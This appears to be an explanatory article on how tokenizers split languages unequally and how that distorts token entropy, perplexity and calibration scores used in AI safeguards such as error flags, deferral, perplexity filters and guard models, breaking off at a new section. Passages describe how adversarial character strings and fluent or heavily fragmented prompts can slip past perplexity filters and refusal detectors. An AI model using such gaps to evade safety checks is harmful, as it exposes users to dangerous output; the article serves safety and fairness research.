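# Tokenization, language and token-level uncertainty as a safety signal in language models

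## Tokens, entropy and confidence as safety signals

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text as a series of tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software around it then picks one. Because the model computes these probabilities anyway, collecting them takes almost no extra computation. Engineers use them as a rough gauge of the model's confidence, since a low probability may indicate a guess.

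Developers use token-level uncertainty to flag answers that are probably false, refer doubtful cases to a person, block suspicious prompts and score text as harmful. But tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat languages very unequally, and the text used to train models is just as uneven. The same score may therefore mean something different for a question in English than for the same question in Hindi or Amharic, so a safeguard that works for English speakers may protect other people less well.

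### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters or bytes and a large body of sample text. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs, joins the most common pair into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary and counts again. Suppose the sample contains "the" eight times, "that" five times and "hat" twice. The pair t-h occurs thirteen times, more than any other, so "th" becomes a unit. The next units are "the" (eight occurrences), "at" (seven) and "that" (five). After these four merges, "the" and "that" are single tokens, while the rarer "hat" still takes two, "h" and "at". To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

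A tokenizer's designer decides when to stop adding tokens to its vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a figure that the fast.ai tutorial *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) takes from the model's original paper. OpenAI's o200k_base, the tokenizer of GPT-4o and GPT-5, has about 200,000.

A script (a writing system) that hardly appears in the sample gets few merges, so its text stays in small pieces, down to single bytes. Splitting text into bytes produces more tokens per character for some scripts than for others, because UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter, and three for a Chinese or Ethiopic character. The Amharic greeting ሰላም (*selam*) has three characters, or nine bytes, and would need nine tokens if the vocabulary had no Ethiopic merges. Users cannot change this. *The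 African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) points out that training freezes the vocabulary, which affects every later request.

The standard early measurement of how token counts differ between languages is *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023). Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues ran the same 2,000 sentences, in 200 languages, through a range of tokenizers. With the tokenizer GPT-4 used, Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 15 times as many tokens as English, and even Portuguese needed about 50% more. One Shan word for "you" took nine tokens, compared with one for the English word. GPT-2's tokenizer split the everyday Arabic word for "why" into letters, although its vocabulary had a dedicated token for the string "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint". Using raw bytes instead of a learned vocabulary does not remove the disparity, since the same text is still over four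 times longer in Burmese or Tibetan than in Chinese.

### Fertility, and how languages compare now

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. Somide measured it in June 2026 on professionally translated sentences, with these results for six of the languages. Here, N'Ko means both the West African script and text written in it. Gemma 4 is a Google model whose weights anyone can download.

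| Language (script) | GPT-4 tokenizer | GPT-5 tokenizer (o200k_base) | Gemma 4 tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (Latin) | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| French (Latin) | 1.71 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| Swahili (Latin) | 2.49 | 1.87 | 2.08 |
| Yoruba (Latin) | 3.14 | 2.26 | 2.55 |
| Amharic (Ethiopic) | 11.92 | 8.97 | 3.04 |
| N'Ko (N'Ko) | 10.87 | 10.87 | 10.73 |

The Amharic row shows that the language doesn't inherently require nine or twelve tokens per word, since a tokenizer with better coverage of the script uses only three. None of these three tokenizers encodes N'Ko as efficiently.

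*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares Indian languages with English by counting total tokens for the same sentences instead of tokens per word. On o200k_base, Hindi needs 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Tamil 1.98 times, Odia 5.01 times, and Santali in its own Ol Chiki script 13.72 times. With GPT-4's earlier tokenizer, Hindi needed 4.78 times as many and Tamil 7.63, so most of the excess has gone for the big Indian languages. Santali got slightly worse, rising from 12.76. With the vocabulary that the Indian company Sarvam built for its 30B model, Odia needs only 1.43 times as many tokens as English and Santali 1.81 times.

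Script accounts for much of this. Arimbur and colleagues compared South Asian texts with the same texts typed in Latin letters. On GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin versions needed a quarter to a half as many tokens, while on o200k_base both versions needed about the same number for most languages. Script can't account for all of it, though. Mizo uses Latin letters and still needs 1.81 times as many tokens as English on o200k_base, presumably because there is little Mizo on the web.

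Newer tokenizers don't always produce fewer tokens. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation, according to which Claude Opus 4.7 and later models turn the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier Claude models.

Fertility is an imperfect measure because it depends on what counts as a word, and a single Zulu word can carry the meaning of an English clause. Somide converts fertility into a cost ratio by dividing each language's tokens per word by the English figure, which overstates the extra tokens per sentence wherever a language uses fewer, longer words. The total counts for India don't have this problem. An average can also hide which words are split into many tokens. Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fertility*, therefore proposed measuring the share of common words that remain single tokens. Hindi had the lowest share of the languages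 compared on all six tokenizers they tested.

The pieces are often not meaningful either. Arimbur and colleagues found that, in Hindi and Marathi, no tokenizer they tested made more than 35% of its within-word cuts at boundaries between units of meaning, such as a stem and its ending. A model that predicts such fragments makes several small predictions about spelling where an English word would need one prediction about meaning.

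### From probabilities to scores

The simplest score is the probability of the token that the model produced, usually as a logarithm (a "log-probability", or "logprob" in programmers' documentation). Token entropy describes the whole set of options at that step:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and natural logarithms give the entropy in nats. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold", so the entropy is about 0.90 nats. It would be zero if one token had all the probability, and about 12.2 nats if the model spread it evenly over 200,000 tokens.

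Token probabilities can be combined into a single score for a whole answer in more than one way. The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. For four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.324 and its natural logarithm is −1.13. Dividing by four gives a per-token average of −0.28. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with the sign reversed, here about 1.33. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Because the sum grows in magnitude with the number of tokens and the average does not, the choice between them matters when two languages need different numbers of tokens for the same answer.

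These scores take little compute, and *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that they often perform about as well as methods that take far more. However, they mix several kinds of uncertainty. A model may give a high probability to Paris as the answer but split that probability between starting with "Paris" and starting with "It is Paris". This uncertainty about wording lowers the sequence probability just as uncertainty about the fact would.

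Semantic entropy is meant to exclude uncertainty about wording. The system asks the same question several times with some randomness, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups: H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If four of five answers agree that a bank's profit rose and one contradicts them, the semantic entropy is about 0.50 nats. If all five agree, it is zero, even if they are worded differently. The method requires several generations per question and a second program that can tell, in the user's language, whether two answers mean the same thing. Pesaranghader and Li stress that a model that gives the same wrong answer every time looks certain under both semantic entropy and token entropy.

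### Ranking errors and stating honest odds

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of all the answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n answers into groups B by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

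ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their values. It is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, so 100% means perfect sorting and 50% is no better than guessing.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Here are three imaginary scores for those answers, with ECE computed over confidence bands 0.1 wide.

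| Score | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on four, 0.5 on two | 0.9 on one, 0.5 on three | 0.10 | 71% |
| B | 0.99 on all | 0.95 on all | 0.37 | 100% |
| C | 0.6 on all | 0.6 on all | 0 | 50% |

Score A gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, of which four are right (80%), and five a confidence of 0.5, of which two are right (40%). Confidence exceeds accuracy by ten points in both groups, so the ECE is 0.10. The AUROC compares each wrong answer with each right one, which makes 24 pairs. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in 12 pairs and the higher in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 17/24, or 71%.

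Score B separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but is badly calibrated. A cut-off at 0.97 would catch every error, but a developer who read 0.95 as a 95% chance of being correct would release all four wrong answers. Score C's average exactly matches the actual accuracy, but the score doesn't help the developer choose which answers to check.

Vashurin and colleagues turn raw scores into readable confidence by collecting answers of known quality, grouping them by score, and reporting the average quality of each group. This would fix B, but no rescaling can fix C because the information is missing. The method also needs checked answers, which are scarce in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training models). Pesaranghader and Li recommend ECE as a guard against confident errors. ECE can expose an overconfident system, but it can't flag a single new answer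 because it is calculated from a batch of answers whose correctness is already known.

### Safeguards that use these numbers

Each safeguard below acts when a score crosses a threshold. Using one threshold for all languages causes separate problems, but even within one language, a score that is too high or too low can hurt the user.

- An error flag marks an answer as doubtful when its entropy or perplexity is high. If the score is too confident, the user reads a false statement without a warning. If it is too doubtful, warnings turn up on sound answers and people learn to ignore them.
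- Deferral passes the uncertain case to a person. Vashurin and colleagues call this kind of abstention crucial where errors are costly, as in healthcare. A missed case means that a patient acts on bad advice nobody reviewed. A false alarm means waiting for a human over a question the system had answered correctly, and it lowers the coverage of answers, the share of cases handled automatically.
- Routing works the same way with a larger model in place of the person. A small, cheap model answers first, and the system sends the question on if confidence is low. An overconfident small model leaves the user with its mistake when a better answer was available. An underconfident one costs time and money, and more of both in languages that need more tokens.
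- A perplexity filter reads the prompt before the model answers it. Some attacks append strings of near-random characters that push a model into giving forbidden help, and such strings have very high perplexity. The filter lets through a harmful request in fluent prose. It may also block a harmless request in a language or a technical notation that the scoring model has rarely seen.
- Refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", so the probability of those first tokens indicates how close a model is to refusing. A reading that is too low lets a dangerous request pass as an ordinary one, and a reading that is too high stops a nurse's question about drug doses. A list of English openings will also miss a refusal in Tamil.
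- A guard model is a separate model that scores prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, often through the probability it gives to the word "unsafe". When it scores too low, a user receives instructions for self-harm or becomes the target of abuse. When it scores too high, it censors innocent speech, and the user usually gets no explanation.

False alarms deserve as much attention as misses. If filters and queues keep holding up a non-English speaker's harmless questions, that person gets worse service than an English speaker, even if the system never gives them a dangerous answer.

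### Which commercial interfaces still return probabilities

Outside developers can build most of these safeguards only if the model's provider shares token probabilities, and the leading companies now share less than they used to. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* (2026) tells developers to remove all requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which turns off the step-by-step work before an answer. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two models give no token probabilities.

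Even with reasoning off, models may return incomplete log-probabilities. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* (2026) tested earlier models and got log-probabilities for the chosen token from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, but requests for two or more alternatives on 5.2 and 5.4 returned server errors. One developer later got 5.4 to return twenty alternatives. Without the alternatives, a developer can still calculate perplexity but not entropy.

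Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini models, then left them out of newer ones within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature on the company's cloud platform as a way to build more reliable applications. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* (2026), J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none. The reply was that this was the intended behaviour for all 3.X models. Anthropic lets developers use Claude through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, but its *OpenAI SDK 相容性* ("OpenAI SDK compatibility") documentation lists the log-probability field as ignored.

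That leaves outsiders with a few options. They can run a model with downloadable weights and inspect everything it computes. They can sample several answers and measure disagreement, as in semantic entropy, which needs only the text. Or they can have a second, open model score the first one's output, though Pesaranghader and Li warn that this measures the second model's uncertainty. The second model's tokenizer and training then also matter for a user writing in Amharic.

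### Three explanations in dispute

Researchers have offered three explanations for why these scores behave differently across languages. First, the tokenizer may distort the measurement, so that a model equally sure of an answer in two languages gets different scores because one version has more tokens. Second, training may be uneven, so that the model knows less, or judges its own knowledge less well, in languages it has seldom seen. Third, there may be a usable signal in every language, and only the formula and cut-off that turn it into a decision fail.

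## The case that tokenization distorts the signal

One argument against comparing token-level scores across languages is that token entropy and perplexity are measured per token, and the amount of text in a token varies by language. With GPT-4's tokenizer, an English word takes a little over one token on average and an Amharic word takes nearly twelve, so the same formula measures uncertainty roughly per word in English and per word fragment in Amharic.

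### Splitting an answer moves its uncertainty around

Suppose an answer consists of the tokens T₁ to Tₙ. The chain rule of probability gives its total entropy:

H(T₁, …, Tₙ) = H(T₁) + H(T₂ | T₁) + … + H(Tₙ | T₁, …, Tₙ₋₁)

Each term is the uncertainty about one token given the earlier ones. The rule follows from multiplying the token probabilities, because logarithms turn a product into a sum.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Byte Language Models* that total entropy is the same under any two tokenizers, provided each is lossless and always splits a given text the same way. Each text then corresponds to exactly one token sequence with the same probability, and entropy depends only on the probabilities. A finer tokenizer therefore spreads the same total uncertainty over more tokens.

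For example, someone asks a model which town has the nearest eye clinic, and the model gives four towns a probability of 25% each. In English, each town's name is a single token, so that token has an entropy of 2 bits, where 1 bit is a choice between two equally likely options. In a fragmented script, each name takes six tokens. All four names start with the same token, so its entropy is 0. The second token narrows four names to two (1 bit), and the third narrows two to one (1 bit). The last three tokens complete a name that is already certain, so each has an entropy of 0.

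A tokenizer can realistically split a word into six tokens. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) reports how several models' tokenizers split the same twelve Ukrainian legal terms. Meta's Llama 3.3 averaged 3.6 tokens per word, and Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 6.6.

The first two columns of figures below give the scores for this example. The last two add 0.3 bits of spelling noise to every token, to represent a model's slight uncertainty about how to continue a word even when the word itself is settled. Giving about 5% of the probability to one wrong continuation produces roughly this much noise.

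| Score (bits) | English, 1 token | Fragmented, 6 tokens | English with noise | Fragmented with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Mean per token | 2 | 0.33 | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Maximum | 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| First token | 2 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Without noise, only the total uncertainty summed over tokens is the same in both languages. A developer who flags answers with a mean above 1 bit per token would catch the English guess but miss the other, although both are one-in-four guesses. A detector that reads only the first token would find no uncertainty in the fragmented script.

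Taking the maximum helps, but it still captures only half the uncertainty, which is split across two tokens. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) describes a system that applies this rule when writing configurations for network equipment, where the tokenizer may cut an interface name such as "ge-0/0/10" into several tokens. The system uses the highest entropy among the pieces as the entropy of the whole name. This works if nearly all the uncertainty is in one piece. In the example with the four towns, you would have to add the entropies of each word's pieces to get the right figure.

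Once there is noise, the sum fails too, because it exaggerates uncertainty in a fragmented language, whereas averaging dilutes it. The fragmented answer now has 3.8 bits against 2.3 for English, so a threshold of 3 bits on the sum would flag the fragmented answer and pass the English one. The error also grows with length. In a twenty-word answer with the same proportions, spelling noise alone would contribute 36 bits in the fragmented script and 6 in English.

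Spelling noise is consistent with the proof that the total stays the same, because the proof compares two ways of tokenizing texts from the same distribution. The noise changes that distribution, since the model assigns some probability to misspelled names. A script that is split into more tokens has more places where this can happen.

Unlike in the example, the entropies measured for a real answer add up to the total only on average. Each conditional entropy in the chain rule is an average over all the ways the answer could have begun, whereas software measures the entropy only along the path the model took.

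### Why some tokens are nearly certain

The way computers store text routinely produces zeros like those in the example. In UTF-8, every character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, takes three bytes. Written in hexadecimal, the first byte is always E0. The second is A4 for half of the characters and A5 for the other half, and the third can take 64 values. The letter क (*ka*) is E0 A4 95, and the vowel sign ी (*ī*) is E0 A5 80.

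A model that writes Hindi one byte at a time spreads its uncertainty about each character over three bytes. The first byte is almost certain to be E0 unless a space or punctuation mark could come next. The second byte can carry at most 1 bit of entropy, and the third can carry up to 6. If the model has 4 bits of uncertainty about the next character, the three entropies might be 0, 1 and 3 bits, with a mean of 1.33. If the tokenizer used one token per character, that token would have an entropy of 4 bits.

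Current tokenizers have merges for common Devanagari sequences, so they rarely split Hindi into single bytes. Santali comes much closer to being split that way, with nearly fourteen times as many tokens as English on GPT-5's tokenizer. Every letter in its Ol Chiki script begins with the same two bytes, E1 and B1, so wherever the tokenizer falls back on bytes, two of every three tokens are nearly certain whatever the text is about.

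Uncertainty is also concentrated at particular points in ordinary words. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) traces the idea to the linguist Zellig Harris, who observed in 1955 that many different letters can follow the end of a word or of a meaningful part of one, but few can follow a letter in the middle. In English, for example, only a handful of letters are likely after "qu". A tokenizer that splits a word or a meaningful part in the middle adds a token with little entropy.

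To measure how much the choice of units matters, Wang and colleagues trained two models of about a billion parameters, one on bytes and one on ordinary tokens. They divided each token's surprise (its negative log-probability) equally among its bytes to compare the models byte by byte. In the byte model, 56.6% of bytes had a surprise below 0.1 bits, compared with 16.3% in the token model. The byte model also had more bytes with a surprise above 4 bits (7.4%, compared with 2.4%). Most of the difference disappeared when Wang and colleagues averaged the byte model's surprise over the bytes in each of the token model's tokens. Much the same text was hard for both models to predict, and their scores differed mostly because of the units.

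Tokenizer training has the opposite effect to fragmentation, because each merge puts a predictable continuation inside a token. Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*, trained tokenizers on between a thousand and a hundred million characters of English. With more training text, the entropy of a token on its own rose from about 7 bits to 10.5, while its entropy given the previous three or four tokens fell from about 1 bit to nearly zero. That fall is probably overstated, because they estimated it by counting sequences in a limited test text, where a long sequence that occurs only once looks perfectly predictable. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, found a similar pattern inside trained models, where tokens depended less on their immediate neighbours as byte-pair merging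 went further. In languages with few merges, each fragment depends heavily on the one before it.

### How a harder text gets a lower perplexity

Perplexity has the same weakness as mean entropy, because it is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. Suppose an English text of 20 tokens has a total surprisal of 60 bits under a model. That is 3 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of 2³, or 8. Suppose its translation into a language that the tokenizer splits more finely has a total surprisal of 90 bits over 60 tokens. That is 1.5 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of about 2.8. The translation's total surprisal is 50% higher, but its perplexity is only about a third of the English figure.

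Token counts can differ by much more than a factor of three. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that Odia needs about ten times as many tokens as English on a Qwen3 tokenizer, for texts with similar numbers of characters. If an Odia text had the same total surprisal of 60 bits as the English one, its perplexity would be about 1.2.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, reports GPT-2's perplexity on parallel sentences in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. GPT-2 learned almost entirely from English, but its perplexity is best in Russian. On a separate test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, it was right 97% of the time in English and 43% in Russian, where guessing would give 50%. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, also has its best perplexity in Russian among those four languages, although Russian made up very little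 of its training text. In both cases, the tokenizer cuts Russian into many small pieces, most of which are easy to predict from the ones before.

A filter that blocks high-perplexity prompts could therefore let through text in an unfamiliar language because the tokenizer split it into many small pieces, although other unfamiliar text does get high perplexity.

Scores for a model's own answers can mislead in the same way. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) gave two models questions along with passages that contained the answer. They measured uncertainty as the average negative log-probability per token, reasoning that this makes sequences of different lengths comparable. Here are the ranges across three placements of the relevant passage.

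| Model and language | Mean uncertainty per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 0.095–0.098 | 94–95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Hindi | 0.076–0.081 | 58–63% |
| Llama 3 8B, English | 0.224–0.228 | 90–95% |
| Llama 3 8B, Hindi | 0.280–0.286 | 39–52% |

Hindi had both the lowest average uncertainty and the lowest accuracy of the five languages tested on Qwen. A single uncertainty threshold would have treated Qwen's Hindi answers as the most trustworthy. Dilution predicts this pattern, but the result isn't proof, because the English and Hindi questions came from different datasets and some of the accuracy gap may come from the questions. Dilution also wouldn't explain why Llama's uncertainty was higher in Hindi than in English, unless another effect outweighed it.

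Other evidence also suggests that token counts don't determine perplexity by themselves. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) compares old texts with modernised versions of the same sentences. In two of its collections, the old texts needed about 25–30% more tokens than the modernised versions, but their perplexities rose by very different amounts. Rare vocabulary, sentence structure and style mattered more than the number of tokens. The tokenizer can still distort a perplexity in either direction and by a large factor.

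### The tokenizations that the score leaves out

The proof that splitting leaves total entropy unchanged assumed that each text has only one token sequence, but in real models a text can have several. If a vocabulary contains a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, a model can write the string "cab" in four ways: as one token, as "ca" and "b", as "c" and "ab", or letter by letter. The probability of the string is the sum over all four. Standard software scores only the sequence that the tokenizer would produce, so it underestimates the string's probability under the model. Adding up all the alternatives, which researchers call marginalising over tokenizations, is usually impractical because their number grows exponentially with the length of the string.

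Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated how much the standard score leaves out. They divided each text into blocks of roughly one word and sampled alternative ways of tokenizing each block according to the model's probabilities. They weighted 30 samples per text to estimate the total probability across all tokenizations. The error is the percentage by which a text's surprise falls when the alternatives are included.

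With GPT-2, the error was 0.3% on news, 0.45% on Wikipedia, 1.6% on Twitter posts and 2% on transcribed speeches. With BLOOM, the error on the same speeches was only 0.23%, so the 2% is particular to GPT-2. BLOOM's error was 0.1% in French and Vietnamese, 0.46% in Chinese, 1% in Urdu and 1.3% in Basque. Most of the error comes from long, rare words. GPT-2 assigned more than 99.9% of the probability to the standard tokenization for 90% of the words in Wikipedia, but less than half for words such as "temnospondyls".

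This error is small: 1.3% of a 90-bit total is just over 1 bit, while spreading that total over 60 tokens instead of 20 cuts the average by two thirds. The error is larger in Urdu and Basque than in French, which fits the general pattern, but it can't explain large score differences between languages. The two models are small and old, and no language in the test was as fragmented as Santali, so the error may be larger for other models and languages.

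Alternative tokenizations cause a second problem when a model is writing, because it can generate the same text as different sequences of tokens. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, sent models each prompt 100 times and looked for answers with identical text but different numbers of tokens. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into the same German text twice, once with 26 tokens and once with 28. In German, the longest version of an answer had up to 15% more tokens than the shortest. For one of OpenAI's GPT models, such differences appeared in at least 7% of the Turkish and Swahili prompts, and they were more common in minority languages generally.

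Chatzi and colleagues were interested in price, since customers pay per token, but the number of tokens also affects averages. If the total surprise were equal, the version with 28 tokens would have a mean surprise per token about 7% lower than the one with 26, though both would look the same to a reader. They propose restricting the model to standard tokenizations as it writes, and found that this hardly affected the quality of its output.

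### What a string gains from having its own token

The other assumption behind a stable total is that the model learns the right probabilities however the tokenizer splits the text, as a perfect model would. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) tested whether real models do this by estimating how the probability of a string such as "hello" would change if the vocabulary had no token for it and the tokenizer had to split it into "he" and "llo".

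It is hard to measure how having its own token affects a string's probability. Comparing strings that have their own token with strings that don't is misleading, because the first group is more common and would have higher probabilities anyway. Splitting "hello" by hand and scoring it with the same model doesn't work either, because the model saw only the unsplit version in training. Training a separate model with each token left out would show the effect but would take far too much compute.

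Lesci and colleagues measured how a string's average log-probability changes when the string has its own token. Byte-pair encoding adds tokens in a fixed order until it reaches the size that the designer chose, such as 32,000. The string in place 31,999 therefore gets a token and the string in place 32,001 doesn't, although the two are about equally common. Economists use the same approach, called regression discontinuity, to compare pupils who barely passed an exam with those who barely failed. The researchers ran the algorithm past the cut-off to see which strings would have come next, trained models with the shorter vocabulary, and compared the strings on either side. If having a token made no difference, the average log-probabilities would follow a smooth line through the cut-off, so any jump there is the effect of having a token.

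In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72. The estimate for the same strings without their own token was −10.60, or 2.88 nats lower, so having a token made a string roughly 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. Strings without a token also varied more in probability from one context to another.

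The effect may persist in better models. It was about as large with 850 million parameters as with 340 million, and it grew slowly over most of the training run. But these models were tiny by current standards and learned only English, and the method measures the effect only near the cut-off, where losing a token usually means splitting a string in two. Multiplying 1 nat by the number of cuts in an Amharic word is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the effect on that word.

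The sum and the average can also rank these strings differently. The split string has the higher total surprisal, at 10.60 nats against 7.72 for the string with its own token. But if the split string takes two tokens, it averages 5.3 nats per token, so its perplexity is lower.

Splitting text into more tokens doesn't always make a model's predictions worse. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating tokenizers, measured the average surprise per byte of models with different tokenizers. More fragmentation went with slightly worse predictions in the 31 languages the models were trained on, but with better predictions in languages missing from the training text. The suggested reason is that, in an unfamiliar language, short, common fragments lead to spread-out but well-calibrated predictions, while longer tokens that the model never properly learned lead to worse ones. Fragmentation therefore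 affects what a model learns as well as how its scores add up, and whether it helps or hurts prediction depends on how much of the language was in the training text.

### Dividing by something other than tokens

If tokens are the wrong unit, scores can be measured per character or per byte instead. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces this principle to a 2019 note by Sabrina Mielke. Scores per token aren't comparable between models that split text differently, but scores per character or per byte are, because the text fixes those counts. This works well within one language, but between languages the counts depend on the writing system.

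We can extend the earlier example to show what each choice does. The English text still has 60 bits of surprisal, and its translation, which we now assume is in Hindi, has 90. We add a Chinese translation that has 60 bits, the same as the English. The counts are invented but plausible, and for simplicity every Hindi or Chinese character takes three bytes.

| Divide the total by | English | Hindi | Chinese |
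|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (whole text) | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Tokens (20, 60 and 24) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Characters (80, 80 and 24) | 0.75 | 1.13 | 2.5 |
| Bytes (80, 240 and 72) | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

Dividing by tokens makes the Hindi text look half as surprising as the English when it is really half as surprising again.

Dividing by the number of characters removes the tokenizer from the calculation and gives the correct relation between English and Hindi. It fails for Chinese, where a single character carries as much information as several letters, so an equally predictable text looks more than three times as surprising.

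Dividing by bytes gives Chinese almost the same score as English, because a Chinese text has fewer characters but each takes three bytes. Hindi characters also take three bytes each, but a Hindi text doesn't have fewer of them, so its score is too low. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), which compares tokenizers across 100 languages, lists these differences in bytes per character as a limitation of its results.

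Byte-level perplexity shares this flaw. *zip2zip* (2025), which describes a tokenizer that adapts while the model is running, calculates it by taking the η-th root of the perplexity per token, where η is the number of bytes per token. In the example, English and Hindi both have four bytes per token, so perplexities of 8 and 2.8 per token become 1.68 and 1.30 per byte, and the harder text still looks easier.

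The byte discount doesn't always decide the result, though. Tamil and Bengali letters take three bytes each, yet according to *TokEval*, both languages have far more surprise per byte than German or Spanish with every tokenizer. Something other than the encoding must be making these languages harder for the models.

Words are no better as a unit because, as with fertility, the result depends on what counts as a word. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025), which proposes a fairer way to build vocabularies, points out that many languages have no clear equivalent of the space-separated English word. Somide adds that the standard rules for finding word boundaries work poorly in Kinyarwanda, isiXhosa and Ethiopic script.

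The remaining option is to compare whole sentences that mean the same thing, as in the first row of the table, and let the number of tokens, characters and bytes vary. Ryan Cotterell and colleagues used a version of this in 2018, dividing the total for every language by the number of characters in the English translation. The division gives a figure of familiar size and doesn't affect the comparison, because the denominator is the same for every language.

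*Apples to Apples?* tests these units most thoroughly, using 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of each other, so no language had more material than another. The paper then ranks the models on parallel sentences and checks whether each score simply followed the number of units it was divided by. A correlation of −1 between the two would mean that the languages with the most units always got the lowest, and so the best, scores.

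| Score | Correlation with the number of its own units |
|---|---|
| Perplexity per token | −0.93 |
| Surprise per byte | −0.94 |
| Surprise per character | −0.81 |

The total for each sentence had no significant correlation with the number of tokens (−0.19), bytes (0.14) or characters (−0.38). Models with small vocabularies had better perplexity than those with large ones in nearly every language, simply because they cut text into more pieces. Chinese came last when scored per character or per byte. With only ten languages, a correlation of −0.38 could easily reflect a real relation, so the result shows only that sentence totals are much less biased than the alternatives, not that they are unbiased.

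Sentence totals have weaknesses too. They vary with the translator's choices, and rankings were unstable with fewer than about 100 sentences, stabilizing at around 500. Languages may also differ in how much information a typical translation carries. Spelling noise inflates totals, as in the example with the four towns, so a fragmented language can look harder than it should.

The bigger difficulty for a safeguard is that parallel sentences exist in test sets but not in live use. When a patient asks a question in Hindi, there is no English version of the answer to compare it with. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* lists exact methods for turning token probabilities into probabilities of words, characters or bytes. These methods make two tokenizers comparable on the same Hindi answer, but they don't make Hindi comparable with English.

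Another approach compares an answer with text from the same conversation. *Ask a Local* (2025), which detects false statements with several specialised models, rescales each model's word-level perplexities so that the words of the user's question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It assumes that the question contains no false statements, so anything that raises or lowers the question's perplexity is unrelated to falsehood. The method leaves out the first few tokens, which tend to have unusually high values. The rescaling is meant to make perplexities comparable between models, but it would also remove a constant difference between languages. It would not help where the question uses ordinary words and the answer is full of medical terms that are split into many tokens.

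A developer could also estimate one correction per language from a parallel test set. If Hindi sentences have an average total surprisal of 90 bits and their English equivalents 60, multiplying every Hindi score by two thirds would put the two languages on the same scale. But the extra Hindi surprisal comes from spelling noise, strings without their own tokens, and anything the model never learned because it saw too little Hindi. Removing the first two effects makes the score fairer, but removing the third would hide uncertainty that the user needs to know about.

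## The case that uneven training is the main cause

Uneven training could make confidence less reliable outside English even if the tokenizer distorted nothing. A model trained on a vast amount of English and very little Yoruba has learned fewer facts in Yoruba and has had less training in predicting Yoruba text. On this view, fragmentation is a by-product of the same scarcity that makes confidence unreliable, because a language that is scarce in the tokenizer's training text is usually scarce in the model's too.

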